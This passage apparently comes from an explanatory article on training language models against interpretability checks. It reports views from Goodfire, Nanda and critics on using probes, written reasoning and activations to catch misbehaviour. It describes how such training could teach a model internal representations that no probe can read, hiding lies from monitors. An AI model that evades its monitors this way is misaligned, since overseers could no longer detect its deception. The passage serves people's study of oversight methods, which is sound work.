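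The critics still question how developers will check the result. If developers train on behaviour, they can still examine the model's written reasoning, and if they train on that too, they can examine its activations. Once they train on activations, finding no problem there may mean only that the activations have become harder to interpret. Goodfire proposes training with interpretability methods that need little compute and testing with different methods that need more. It concedes that current methods share assumptions about how networks represent information, so both sets could miss a representation that violates those assumptions.

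Nanda thinks that regularly retraining the probe while the model trains is risky. Each new probe closes off the model's current alternative encoding and may make the penalty more effective, but over many rounds the model may learn representations that no such probe can read. A fixed probe puts less pressure on the model to become unreadable, and developers can probably train a new one afterwards. He acknowledges that this is a guess. He also questions how much would be lost if probes stopped working, since he does not yet trust any lie detector based on internal states. One critic replies that companies tend to keep using a helpful technique until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use it.
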